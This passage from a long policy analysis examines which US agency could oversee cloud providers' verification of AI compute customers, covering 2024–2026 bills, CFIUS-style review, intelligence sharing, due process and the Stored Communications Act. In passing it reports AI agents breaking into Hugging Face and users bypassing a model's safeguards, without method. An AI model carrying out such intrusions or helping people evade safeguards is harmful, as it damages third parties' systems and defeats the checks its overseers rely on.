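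The framework did not settle who would be in charge. The senators listed four options: a coordinating body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. They cited the Energy Department's supercomputing expertise and its experience with classified information as strengths. They considered a new agency because, they wrote, the risks "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

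In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill that combined two of these options. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, under a new Senate-confirmed under secretary. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the office would have issued mandatory customer verification standards for cloud providers and for sellers of advanced chips. A provider dealing with a foreign person would have had to:

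- collect the customer's name, IP address, place of use and beneficial ownership, plus anything else that the new office and BIS considered appropriate;
- keep these records and protect the customer's privacy;
- identify and report potential customers or transactions that could threaten national security;
- report to the office on how it was applying the standards.

The bill's duty to report risky customers went further than Commerce's proposed rule from the same year, which would have required reports only when foreigners trained certain large models. The bill set no minimum size for a rental, so a provider would have had to check even a foreign student renting one server. Owners of data centers capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second would have had to report the site's location and their own names, but not their customers' names.

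Customer A, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, pays about $28,800 a day for its 400 chips at $3 an hour each. A provider that failed to check A could have owed fines of up to 35 times that amount for each day. Prison terms would have applied only to people who knowingly released a model that the office had prohibited.

The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended, and Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

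### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill two years after their framework that left out the framework's independent licensing body. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

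This bill would impose no duties on cloud providers, but they could face some later. Within 360 days the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, possibly by a new agency. The plan must outline "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware use and cloud computing. Such monitoring would go further than customer verification, because the government or the provider would track what customers do as well as who they are. Congress would have to pass another law to put the plan into effect.

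Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding. The blog also argues that compulsory disclosure with fines amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill requires a plan, which suggests that its sponsors want something like that. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

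The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. This official would write rules, receive incident reports, register developers and license private auditors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An earlier draft gave most of this work to CAISI.

Large developers would have to join a public register and disclose their beneficial owners, at least to the Commerce Department, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A developer could hide by not registering. Cloud providers' billing records could expose it, but the published summaries don't mention any requirement for providers to compare their customers with the register.

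The FRONTIER Act and the two Senate bills also make their threshold for developers, initially 10²⁶ operations, hard to lower, even though the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Under the 2024 bill, the commerce secretary could only recommend changes to Congress. The 2025 bill would require a joint resolution to lower the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise it but not lower it.

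Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Michael Lawler, the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The NSA would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would also require NSA access, but the agency could not block a release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Neither bill seems to give the NSA a way to find developers who don't come forward.

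Other proposals from the second half of 2026 would divide AI oversight among still more agencies:

- A July bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that they had published no text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.
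- A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises safety requirements for leading AI laboratories, civil penalties and emergency powers, and doesn't mention cloud providers.

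### Customers A, B and C under the 2024 bill

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would cover cloud providers more fully than any other bill on the list if Congress revived it unchanged.

Under the bill, an American cloud provider would have to ask customer A about its beneficial owners. The bill doesn't define "beneficial owner", but BIS and the new office could also require the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters. The provider would then report A as a possible security risk. A can avoid the check under the November rule by renting fewer chips, but the bill has no minimum. If A split its rentals among several American providers, each would have to check it, and the office could add up their reports.

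However, the office could not stop the rental, because it can prohibit only the release of models. It would have to pass the report to BIS, which could send the provider an "is-informed" letter requiring a license. If A rents from a Malaysian company, the bill probably would not apply. Its definition of a provider isn't limited to American companies, but courts generally assume that a US law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The seller of the chips would have to verify the Malaysian data center, but not the data center's customers.

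Customer B, the Delaware company with hidden foreign owners, would face no checks, because the standards apply only to transactions with foreign persons and the bill counts any company organized under US law as a US person. Commerce's 2024 proposal would at least have required providers to ask American companies whether they had foreign owners. The duties on developers would not apply to B either, because its six-month training run, at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, is below the threshold.

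The broader framework from April 2024 would have included American customers, but it would probably have missed B too. B's chips can perform about 7 percent of 10²⁰ operations a second, and B would need about 14 months to use 10²⁶ operations.

Much lower thresholds would cover B. ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns for strict limits on powerful AI, has drafted a licensing system for any country to adopt. Cloud providers and data centers above 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 45 B200 chips, would need a license and have to verify their customers. Developers would need a license for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, which B would pass in about six weeks. The regulator could then act against B for training without a license, even if it never found out who owned the company. But the 45-chip threshold would also cover many universities and small hosting companies.

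Customer C, who seems to be building hacking tools, is outside the 2024 bill's verification standards because C is a US citizen. The bill might still affect C if C writes the tools with a leading AI model. The model's developer would have to follow the office's standards for reducing cyber risks, so the model might refuse to help. C could then switch to an older or openly published model that the standards didn't cover.

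### Arguments for a new body

Supporters of a new regulator argue that AI needs an agency with a single mission. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new organization to check how people use AI and to license AI software. The argument is stronger for cloud customer verification than for most AI issues, because some customers may fall outside every existing agency's mission. BIS deals with exports, FinCEN with suspicious transactions and CISA with cyberattacks, and a Delaware company training a model in Virginia may involve none of these. A regulator responsible for advanced AI would still have a reason to examine that company.

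A new regulator could also oversee both American and foreign customers, but only if Congress gave it that power. The 2024 bill would have created a new office but limited its customer checks to foreigners, giving up the office's main potential advantage over BIS. The senators may have wanted to avoid the privacy objections to checking Americans, which would be just as strong under a new agency.

Hiring is easier to fix by statute. The 2024 bill would have let the office appoint up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay and dismissal. The House bill on CAISI would allow 15 specially paid experts. The 2024 bill would also have authorized $50 million, five times CAISI's present budget, and required eight agencies to each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

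The bill required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, but not in tracing who owns a company. The Treasury Department, which has that expertise, was not among the eight agencies. An office with this staff could judge B's training run but would be poorly prepared to identify B's owners.

Some supporters care more that the government writes the rules than which agency does it. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged senators to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must at first do the checking itself, because an independent market of private auditors doesn't yet exist. Either argument could also support giving more power to BIS or CAISI.

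ControlAI prefers a civilian regulator to one in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. Its brief for the United States argues that the rules protecting Americans from military and intelligence surveillance would make it hard for a regulator housed there to deal with American companies. This is a serious objection to making the NSA the lead agency for customer verification, which would involve collecting information about thousands of Americans.

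### Objections to a new body

Critics worry that the largest companies would control a new regulator. OpenAI supported licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of leading AI companies of trying to capture regulation to shut out competitors. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in 2026 also distrusted the companies, but concluded that the government needs more power over them.

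Customer verification could favor large companies even if the regulator stayed independent. Amazon or Microsoft can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers, while a small hosting company can't. ControlAI suggests that fees from regulated companies could fund the regulator, as they partly fund the Food and Drug Administration. This would make the problem worse for cloud oversight, because a few providers rent out most of the world's cloud computing and would supply most of the money. Congress could avoid this by funding the regulator from general taxes.

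Others object that a new body would duplicate existing ones. OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint calls for a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The 2024 bill would have given Commerce two under secretaries, one running the new office and one running BIS, with an interest in the same foreign customers. To coordinate the two, its sponsors would have had the new office consult BIS on reporting procedures. Both could have added to the information that providers had to collect, and the commerce secretary could have settled their disagreements.

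BIS has also shown that an existing agency can act quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after a report that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, and Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. A supporter of a new regulator could reply that companies deserve a more predictable process. The 2024 bill would have required the office to explain a decision to prohibit a model, reconsider it on request and allow an appeal to the commerce secretary.

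The political objection is to licensing itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported. The next day, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. He could veto a licensing bill.

Both 2024 proposals that included customer checks also gave the regulator control over the release of models. Supporters can answer that the checks themselves aren't licensing, but opposition to either part of a proposal could defeat both. The Remote Access Security Act, which creates no new agency and doesn't cover the release of models, passed the House easily.

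### How long a new agency takes to start

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created by a law President Obama signed on July 21, 2010, shows how long it can take to set up a new regulator, even with money and staff.

| Date | What had happened | Time since the law |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | The bureau opened and took over consumer protection powers from older agencies | 12 months |
| January 2012 | It got its first director, with about 750 staff, and could begin supervising companies that weren't banks | 17 months |
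| July 2012 | It announced its first enforcement action, against the bank Capital One | 24 months |
| January 2013 | It finished its main mortgage rule, with about 1,000 staff | 30 months |
| January 2014 | The mortgage rule took effect, with more than 1,300 staff | 42 months |

The bureau had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It inherited rules already in force and some experienced staff from the banking agencies, and the Federal Reserve funded it without annual votes in Congress. But its job was harder in some respects, because mortgage lending affects millions of households and its rules had to cover thousands of lenders.

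If Congress created an AI regulator in July 2027 and it moved at the same speed, it would finish its first major rule in January 2030 and begin applying it a year later. If the computing needed for a given ability kept halving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a developer in January 2030 would need about a thirteenth as much computing to match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in July 2027. Customer A's 400 chips could do that training in about eight months.

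The 2024 bill's deadlines were much shorter. Commerce would have had 180 days to set up the office and a year from enactment to issue the customer standards, standards for testing models, a standard evaluation and the regulations to carry out these provisions. The under secretary would have needed Senate confirmation, and posts that require it can stay vacant for a long time. CISA has gone almost two years without a confirmed director.

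Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary directly, which would avoid that delay but make the appointee less independent of the secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the act creates the position in a single line of definitions, with no budget or special hiring powers. The earlier draft, built around CAISI, had authorized $100 million a year. The act also sets three 180-day deadlines for new rules, which the essay concludes would be harder to meet with a new office than with CAISI.

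A small office can be slow too. The Commerce office that reviews foreign technology, which would have run the 2024 cloud rule, grew out of an order that President Trump signed in May 2019. Commerce published the first procedures for these reviews in January 2021 and issued the first ban, on the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, in June 2024.

Congress could shorten the wait by letting BIS run the customer checks until the new regulator had a director and enough staff, with a fixed date for handing over the records. BIS would need new authority over American companies such as B during that period, and Congress might then see less reason to finish the handover.

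## Committee review and access to classified intelligence

The last candidate is an interagency committee, which could start sooner than a new regulator because its members already have staff, offices and security clearances. The usual model is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Its main attraction for cloud oversight is that American intelligence agencies assess the foreign buyer in every full case, a routine that no other candidate has.

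### How CFIUS decides a case

The Treasury Department chairs the committee. The other voting members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Labor take part without voting.

A full case runs like this:

1. The foreign buyer and the American company file a notice. Filing is usually voluntary, but the government generally can't reopen a deal that the committee has cleared.
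2. Treasury picks another member with relevant expertise to lead the case alongside it.
3. The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to assess the threat from the buyer. The committee then considers how sensitive the American business is and what harm could follow.
4. The committee has 45 days for a first review and can take another 45 to investigate.
5. The committee clears the deal, clears it under conditions that the parties accept in a mitigation agreement, or sends it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.

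Parties can instead file a short declaration, which the committee must answer in 30 days.

In 2025 the committee handled 207 notices and 140 declarations, according to CFIUS's annual report to Congress. It investigated 114 of the notices and attached conditions to 25. The president blocked two deals, and buyers abandoned seven others after the committee either found no workable conditions or proposed conditions the buyers rejected.

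Committee reviews can take longer than the time limits suggest. Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, usually to get more time to negotiate, and refiling restarts the clock. Deadlines also stop when government funding lapses, so a budget lapse at one member agency can delay the whole committee. The lapses that affected 2025 cases totaled more than 120 days, and for most of that time only parts of the Department of Homeland Security were unfunded.

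Mitigation agreements could be useful for a customer like A, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. CFIUS has required companies to keep networks separate, limit who can enter a facility, tell the government before moving data, and pay for outside monitors. A committee could similarly let A rent 400 chips if an independent monitor sees its usage records and A asks before renting more.

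The committee then has to check that companies keep their promises. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its members made 40 site visits that year. In 2024 they made 79 visits and the committee imposed five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. It imposed none in 2025, even where it found violations (Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*). The committee could be stricter, since the maximum penalty for breaking an agreement is at least $5 million per violation.

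Shared decisions can also become political. In December 2024 the committee's members could not agree whether to let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June. Presidents have time to settle one or two such cases a year, but not disputes over whether a customer may rent 400 chips.

CFIUS has no authority over cloud rentals today because it can review only foreign control of an American business, some smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, and purchases or leases of real estate near sensitive sites. If the hidden foreign owners of Customer B, the Delaware company, had acquired it as an existing American startup, CFIUS could review the purchase and the president could order them to sell the company. CFIUS could not review B if they had founded it from scratch.

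### Team Telecom and the China Telecom case

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorizes telephone companies and other carriers. A smaller committee, usually called Team Telecom, advises it on applications from carriers with foreign owners and can recommend that it revoke an existing authorization. The attorney general chairs the committee, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are the other members. The Director of National Intelligence writes a threat assessment for this committee too.

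Team Telecom worked informally for years without deadlines. China Mobile applied to carry international calls in 2011, and the FCC did not reject the application until 2019. In April 2020 President Trump formally established the committee, giving it 120 days for a first review and 90 more for difficult cases. The 120 days start only when the chair decides that the applicant has answered the committee's questions.

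The case of China Telecom Americas, the American arm of a Chinese state-owned carrier, shows how intelligence can lead to a decision. The company had held its authorization since the early 2000s, and in 2007 it made written promises to American security officials about its customers' records and communications.

Days after the 2020 order, the Justice Department and other agencies recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom Americas' authorization, and they supplied classified evidence as well as public arguments. The FCC asked the company to respond, opened a formal proceeding that December and revoked the authorization in October 2021. It found that the Chinese government could exploit the company, that the company had broken some of its 2007 promises and that new conditions would not solve the problem. The company had 60 days to stop the services that needed authorization.

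The FCC concluded that the unclassified evidence was sufficient. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed in 2022 and held that China Telecom had no right to more than a hearing on paper. The government therefore won without revealing its secrets, but the case was easy because China Telecom's state ownership was public. Even so, it took about 18 months from recommendation to decision. B, by contrast, has hidden its owners and needs only six months of computing.

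The FCC's order also left a gap for cloud services, because it revoked authority to act as a carrier, which a company does not need to run a data center. The FCC's April proposal, *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), would close part of this gap by barring American carriers from connecting their networks to companies on the Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. China Telecom Americas is on the list. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026) explains that the ban would extend to data centers these companies operate.

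The FCC would use carriers to isolate a data center, much as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the supply of chips. It asked commenters whether it has the authority to do this and whether to limit the ban to certain transactions, according to *FCC Publishes Domestic 214 Covered-List-Based Revocation NPRM in Federal Register* (Telecommunications Law Professionals, 2026). The ban still seems to be a proposal. In November the FCC did bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting American phone numbers directly (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). None of this would affect A or B, because the FCC is concerned with who runs a data center, and they only rent from one.

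### How many customers could a committee review?

Amazon says it has millions of active cloud customers. If one million of the world's cloud customers were foreign, CFIUS would need almost 2,900 years to review them all at its 2025 pace of 347 cases a year. A committee could review only the largest rentals, so policymakers would have to decide where to set the threshold.

Providers don't publish lists of their customers by size, so any answer depends on assumptions. Suppose that a cloud committee could handle 350 cases a year, that each large foreign customer needs one review a year, and that customer sizes follow a common pattern in which the second-largest customer rents half as many chips as the largest, the third-largest a third as many, and so on. Cities and companies roughly follow this pattern. Then:

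number of customers renting at least N chips = chips rented by the largest customer ÷ N.

| Chips rented by the largest foreign customer | Reviews a year at a 335-chip threshold | Reviews a year at a 3,000-chip threshold | Threshold that gives 350 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150 | 17 | 140 chips |
| 200,000 | 600 | 67 | 570 chips |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 330 | 2,900 chips |

All chip counts here are for Nvidia's B200, and 335 of them are just enough to pass the threshold in BIS's November rule. A committee could probably manage a threshold of 3,000 chips even if the largest foreign customer rents a million. It could manage BIS's lower threshold only if that customer rents fewer than about 120,000. Customer A's 400 chips would qualify for review only if the largest customer rents fewer than 140,000.

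Prior approval could let the committee lower its threshold. If two-thirds of large foreign customers came from friendly countries and had already passed a background check, the committee could cut the threshold by two-thirds. In the middle row, it would fall from 570 chips to 190, which would bring A back in. CFIUS has been testing a program that collects information from frequent investors before they propose a deal. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reports that Treasury plans to introduce the fast track in 2027.

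Team Telecom has already had to narrow its work on undersea cables, a much smaller industry than cloud computing. Until this year the FCC sent it every application for an undersea cable. In June 2026 the FCC presumptively exempted applicants from this referral if they certify that they meet high security standards. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements* lists ten such standards. Cloud providers could earn a similar exemption for routine customers. The 2024 proposal would have let them earn one from its identity checks.

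Waiting time is a separate problem. A customer that wants eight chips the same day won't wait 30 days, but one that needs thousands often signs a contract well before the chips are available, so a 30-day check might fit into its schedule. A full review has stages of 45, 45 and 15 days, or 105 days in total. If B could use its chips in the meantime, it would be more than halfway through its six-month run before anyone could stop it.

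B would not apply for review, because it claims to be American. CFIUS has staff who look for unreported deals, using sources such as tips, commercial databases and classified reports. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. A cloud committee would find it harder to spot unreported rentals, because chip rentals, unlike company purchases, rarely make the news. It would need providers to report every large rental, including those by customers who say they are American. That would greatly increase the number of reports, since the largest AI developers are American.

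### Which candidates can see and use intelligence

The US intelligence community has 18 member organizations, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI's intelligence branch, and offices inside the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments. None of them is in the Commerce Department, so BIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and any new regulator inside Commerce all depend on other departments to decide what intelligence to collect and share, although their staff can hold clearances and read classified reports.

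| Candidate | Intelligence office in its own department | What it could do with a classified finding about a customer |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | None | Send a provider a private letter requiring a license, where export law applies, or put the customer on a public list |
| CAISI | None | Advise another agency |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Yes, at Homeland Security | Warn the provider |
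| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | Yes, at Treasury | Ask banks about the customer if it suspects money laundering, or refer the case to Treasury's sanctions office |
| New AI regulator | Depends on where Congress puts it | Depends on the law |
| CFIUS-style committee | Several, through its members | Recommend that the president block the rental, if Congress allows it |

FinCEN and CISA each have an intelligence office in their parent department, but neither can order a provider to refuse a customer. BIS sometimes can, but it has no intelligence office of its own. The existing End-User Review Committee partly makes up for this. Its members, from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, can discuss classified evidence when they decide which foreign companies go on BIS's Entity List of restricted buyers. Adding a company takes a majority vote, and removing one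 takes a unanimous vote. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS apply the list to chip rentals.

Treasury's sanctions office has the broadest power. It can use classified evidence to sanction a foreign company, and every American provider must then stop serving that company and any business in which it owns at least half. If a customer's owners were under sanctions, its provider would have to close the account, but it would first need to know who the owners were.

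An agency that is allowed to read an intelligence report may also need separate permission to act on it. Suppose the NSA learned who owns B by intercepting the owners' messages. If B's provider closed the account the next day, the owners might guess how the government knew and change the way they communicate. The NSA might prefer to keep listening, and other agencies generally need its consent to use the information. A committee brings together the people who want to stop B and the people who want to watch it, so someone can weigh the choice, though the committee may still decide not to stop B.

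### How a warning reaches a cloud provider

Most employees at cloud providers have no security clearance. The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for people at important companies, but a cleared security manager who learns about a customer in a classified briefing is not allowed to tell an uncleared sales manager why that customer's account has to close. Agencies often solve this by writing a short version of the report that leaves out the source, so the recipient can share it.

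Agencies can also make their warnings public. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have collected billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models such as Claude and GPT to train their own. They accept that this technique, called distillation, is legitimate in general, but object to the scale and to the use of middlemen to get around the American companies' terms and regional restrictions.

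The advisory describes cloud providers as one route to the American models. The agencies write that the six companies spread their activity over several providers so that no single provider can detect it. They advise American AI companies to compare information on suspicious activity with cloud platforms and resellers of model access. A lead agency could do this for customer verification, but the advisory leaves it to the AI companies.

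The advisory's marking allows anyone to share it. Two days after its release, WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) passed it on to American water utilities, which have little to do with distillation. A small hosting company could also have read it without a clearance or a contact in Washington.

But a public warning can come late. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked to China* reports that the White House proposed sharing intelligence with American AI companies in April. The advisory came out four and a half months later, three-quarters of the time B needs. Companies may have received private warnings sooner.

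A list of names also helps a provider only if it can connect its customers to those names. If A's parent were Moonshot, the provider in Malaysia would still have to discover that. Customer verification and intelligence therefore depend on each other, since the government may know which companies are dangerous and the provider may know who is paying for the chips.

The three agencies also can't make a provider close an account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions after the advisory, KEYT reported, and sanctions would oblige providers to act. The FCC's Covered List is a useful compromise between a warning and a full investigation. By law, the FCC adds equipment and services to the list only when security agencies or certain other bodies have made a specific finding, and the companies that must comply don't need to see the intelligence. The FCC's proposal would also apply the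 list to affiliates, counting a stake of more than 10 percent as ownership. The 2024 cloud proposal set its ownership test at 25 percent, so a cloud list that used the FCC's threshold could cover more of a named company's affiliates.

### Secret evidence and the customer's right to answer

The leading case on secret evidence in committee reviews is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese citizens. In 2012 it bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training site, and did not notify CFIUS until after the purchase. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them without telling it the reasons or giving it a chance to respond to them.

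The court declined to review the president's judgment about national security, but it ruled that the process was unconstitutional. Because the government was taking away Ralls's property, it had to tell the company about the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The government did not have to disclose classified evidence. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

B could make a similar argument, because a court might well treat its computing contract, worth about $39 million, as property. A new customer that a provider turns away before signing has much less to lose and probably a weaker claim. A is in the weakest position, because foreign companies with no property or presence in the United States generally can't claim these constitutional rights.

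*Ralls* is little help to B if all the important evidence is classified. B would know that the government had cut it off but would have no evidence to rebut. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit noted that it had never decided whether an order that depends critically on classified evidence satisfies due process, because the unclassified evidence had been sufficient in its earlier cases on terrorist organizations. The China Telecom ruling left the question open for the same reason.

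A lead agency would therefore be wise to build a public case even when it has good intelligence. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from listing the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied on facts such as a state award to Xiaomi's founder. It then removed the company from the list.

This is a good argument for customer verification, even though B's false papers would probably pass the provider's check. If the provider has B's signed statement that its owners are American, and payment and login records that suggest otherwise, the agency can show B those documents in court. Officials would use the intelligence to decide where to look, and the provider's files as evidence they could present openly. Police call this practice parallel construction. Critics object that it hides from the accused how the investigation began, so nobody can challenge whether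 the first step was lawful.

Customer C, the US citizen who seems to be building hacking tools, has the strongest rights. The closest comparison is the no-fly list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government had to give Americans on the list notice, unclassified reasons where possible, and a real chance to respond. A secret list of Americans whom cloud providers must refuse would face the same objection, and C might need a cloud account to earn a living.

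An informal warning gives C less protection than an order would. If an agency tells a provider that C looks suspicious and the provider closes the account on its own initiative, a court would usually treat the closure as a private business decision, to which constitutional due process does not apply. The September advisory goes further for suspected distillation, recommending that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspicious users. An innocent user would get worse answers without knowing they were under suspicion. A lead agency could reduce this risk by requiring providers to give customers a reason and a way to appeal, except when an investigator asks for secrecy for a fixed period.

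## Limits on government access to domestic customers' records

Two laws limit what any lead agency could learn from cloud providers about their customers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what providers may tell the government. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits even Congress's power to make providers hand over records.

Both matter most for customer C, the US citizen who seems to be building hacking tools. Customer A, the Malaysian subsidiary, probably has no Fourth Amendment claim, and the government can reach it through export and emergency powers that don't extend to dealings among Americans. Customer B is a Delaware company, so it has Fourth Amendment rights, though the Supreme Court has long given companies less privacy than individuals.

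### Which cloud services the Stored Communications Act covers

The Stored Communications Act covers communication services such as email, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public over a network. In 1986 that meant services such as processing a company's payroll on a distant mainframe. Renting a chip from a cloud provider is much the same, so an ordinary provider almost certainly qualifies.

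Some large customers may fall outside the Act. A provider that builds a data center for one AI developer under a negotiated contract may not be serving "the public". A landlord who supplies floor space and electricity to companies with their own chips isn't providing computing. C, who opened an account on a website, is clearly covered.

Section 2702 of the Act, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids a provider to "knowingly divulge" a customer's records to any governmental entity. That includes every federal agency, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) all start from the same position. The provider may disclose records only:

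- in response to legal process under section 2703;
- with the customer's consent;
- where necessary to provide the service or protect the provider's own rights or property;
- to a government agency, if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it;
- to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, with a report of child sexual abuse material;
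- to certain foreign governments that have agreements with the United States;
- to anyone who isn't a government.

The last exception lets providers share customer records with each other, subject to antitrust law. They could also send records to a private clearinghouse, but a court would probably treat the clearinghouse as part of the government if the government had set it up to receive those records.

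The Act is stricter about content, such as code and data, which a provider generally can't give to private parties either. But a provider that comes across content by accident may give it to the police if it appears to concern a crime, and the Act has no such exception for records. Read literally, it would let C's provider give the police an attack plan it found by accident, but not the name on the account.

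### What a subpoena, a court order and a warrant obtain

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, which is section 2703, gives the government three main tools.

| Tool | What the government must show | What it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation the agency has power to conduct | Name, address, session times, length and type of service, network addresses, card or bank account number |
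| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | The same, plus other records, such as the customer's owners, its stated purpose, and power and traffic readings |
| Warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | All of this, plus code and data |

The text also allows an agency to obtain some stored content with a subpoena if it notifies the customer first. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email, and the Justice Department has generally sought warrants for content since then.

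The choice of lead agency affects which of the records in this table the government could demand. An agency can issue a subpoena only if a statute authorizes it. BIS has that authority under the 2018 export law, CISA's authority covers only the owners of vulnerable equipment, and CAISI has no such authority, so it could not demand even a customer's name. The court order requires a criminal investigation, which BIS's agents can open but a civil regulator can't.

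The names of a company's beneficial owners are not among the records that an agency can get from a cloud provider by subpoena. An agency could therefore get a company's bank account number more easily than the ownership form that verification rules would require the company to fill in. The agency would need a court order or a warrant to get the form, and hiding foreign owners from a cloud provider is not in itself a crime. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the company had lied on a form that federal rules required.

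While preparing its case, an agency can ask a provider to preserve the records it already has. The provider must then keep them for 90 days, and the agency can extend this once for another 90.

### Why a duty to report customers probably needs a statute

Suppose BIS relies on its general powers to order every provider to report customers renting more than 570 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Customer B's provider reports B's name, its declared owner and the number of chips it rents. These are customer records, and BIS is a governmental entity. BIS has issued no subpoena for B's account, B has not consented, and nobody is in danger.

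The provider would risk a BIS fine if it didn't report and a lawsuit from B if it did. The Act protects a provider that relies in good faith on a "statutory authorization", and BIS would argue that its export law is one. But a court would probably agree with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which objected to the 2024 training reports on the ground that general powers don't override such a specific law.

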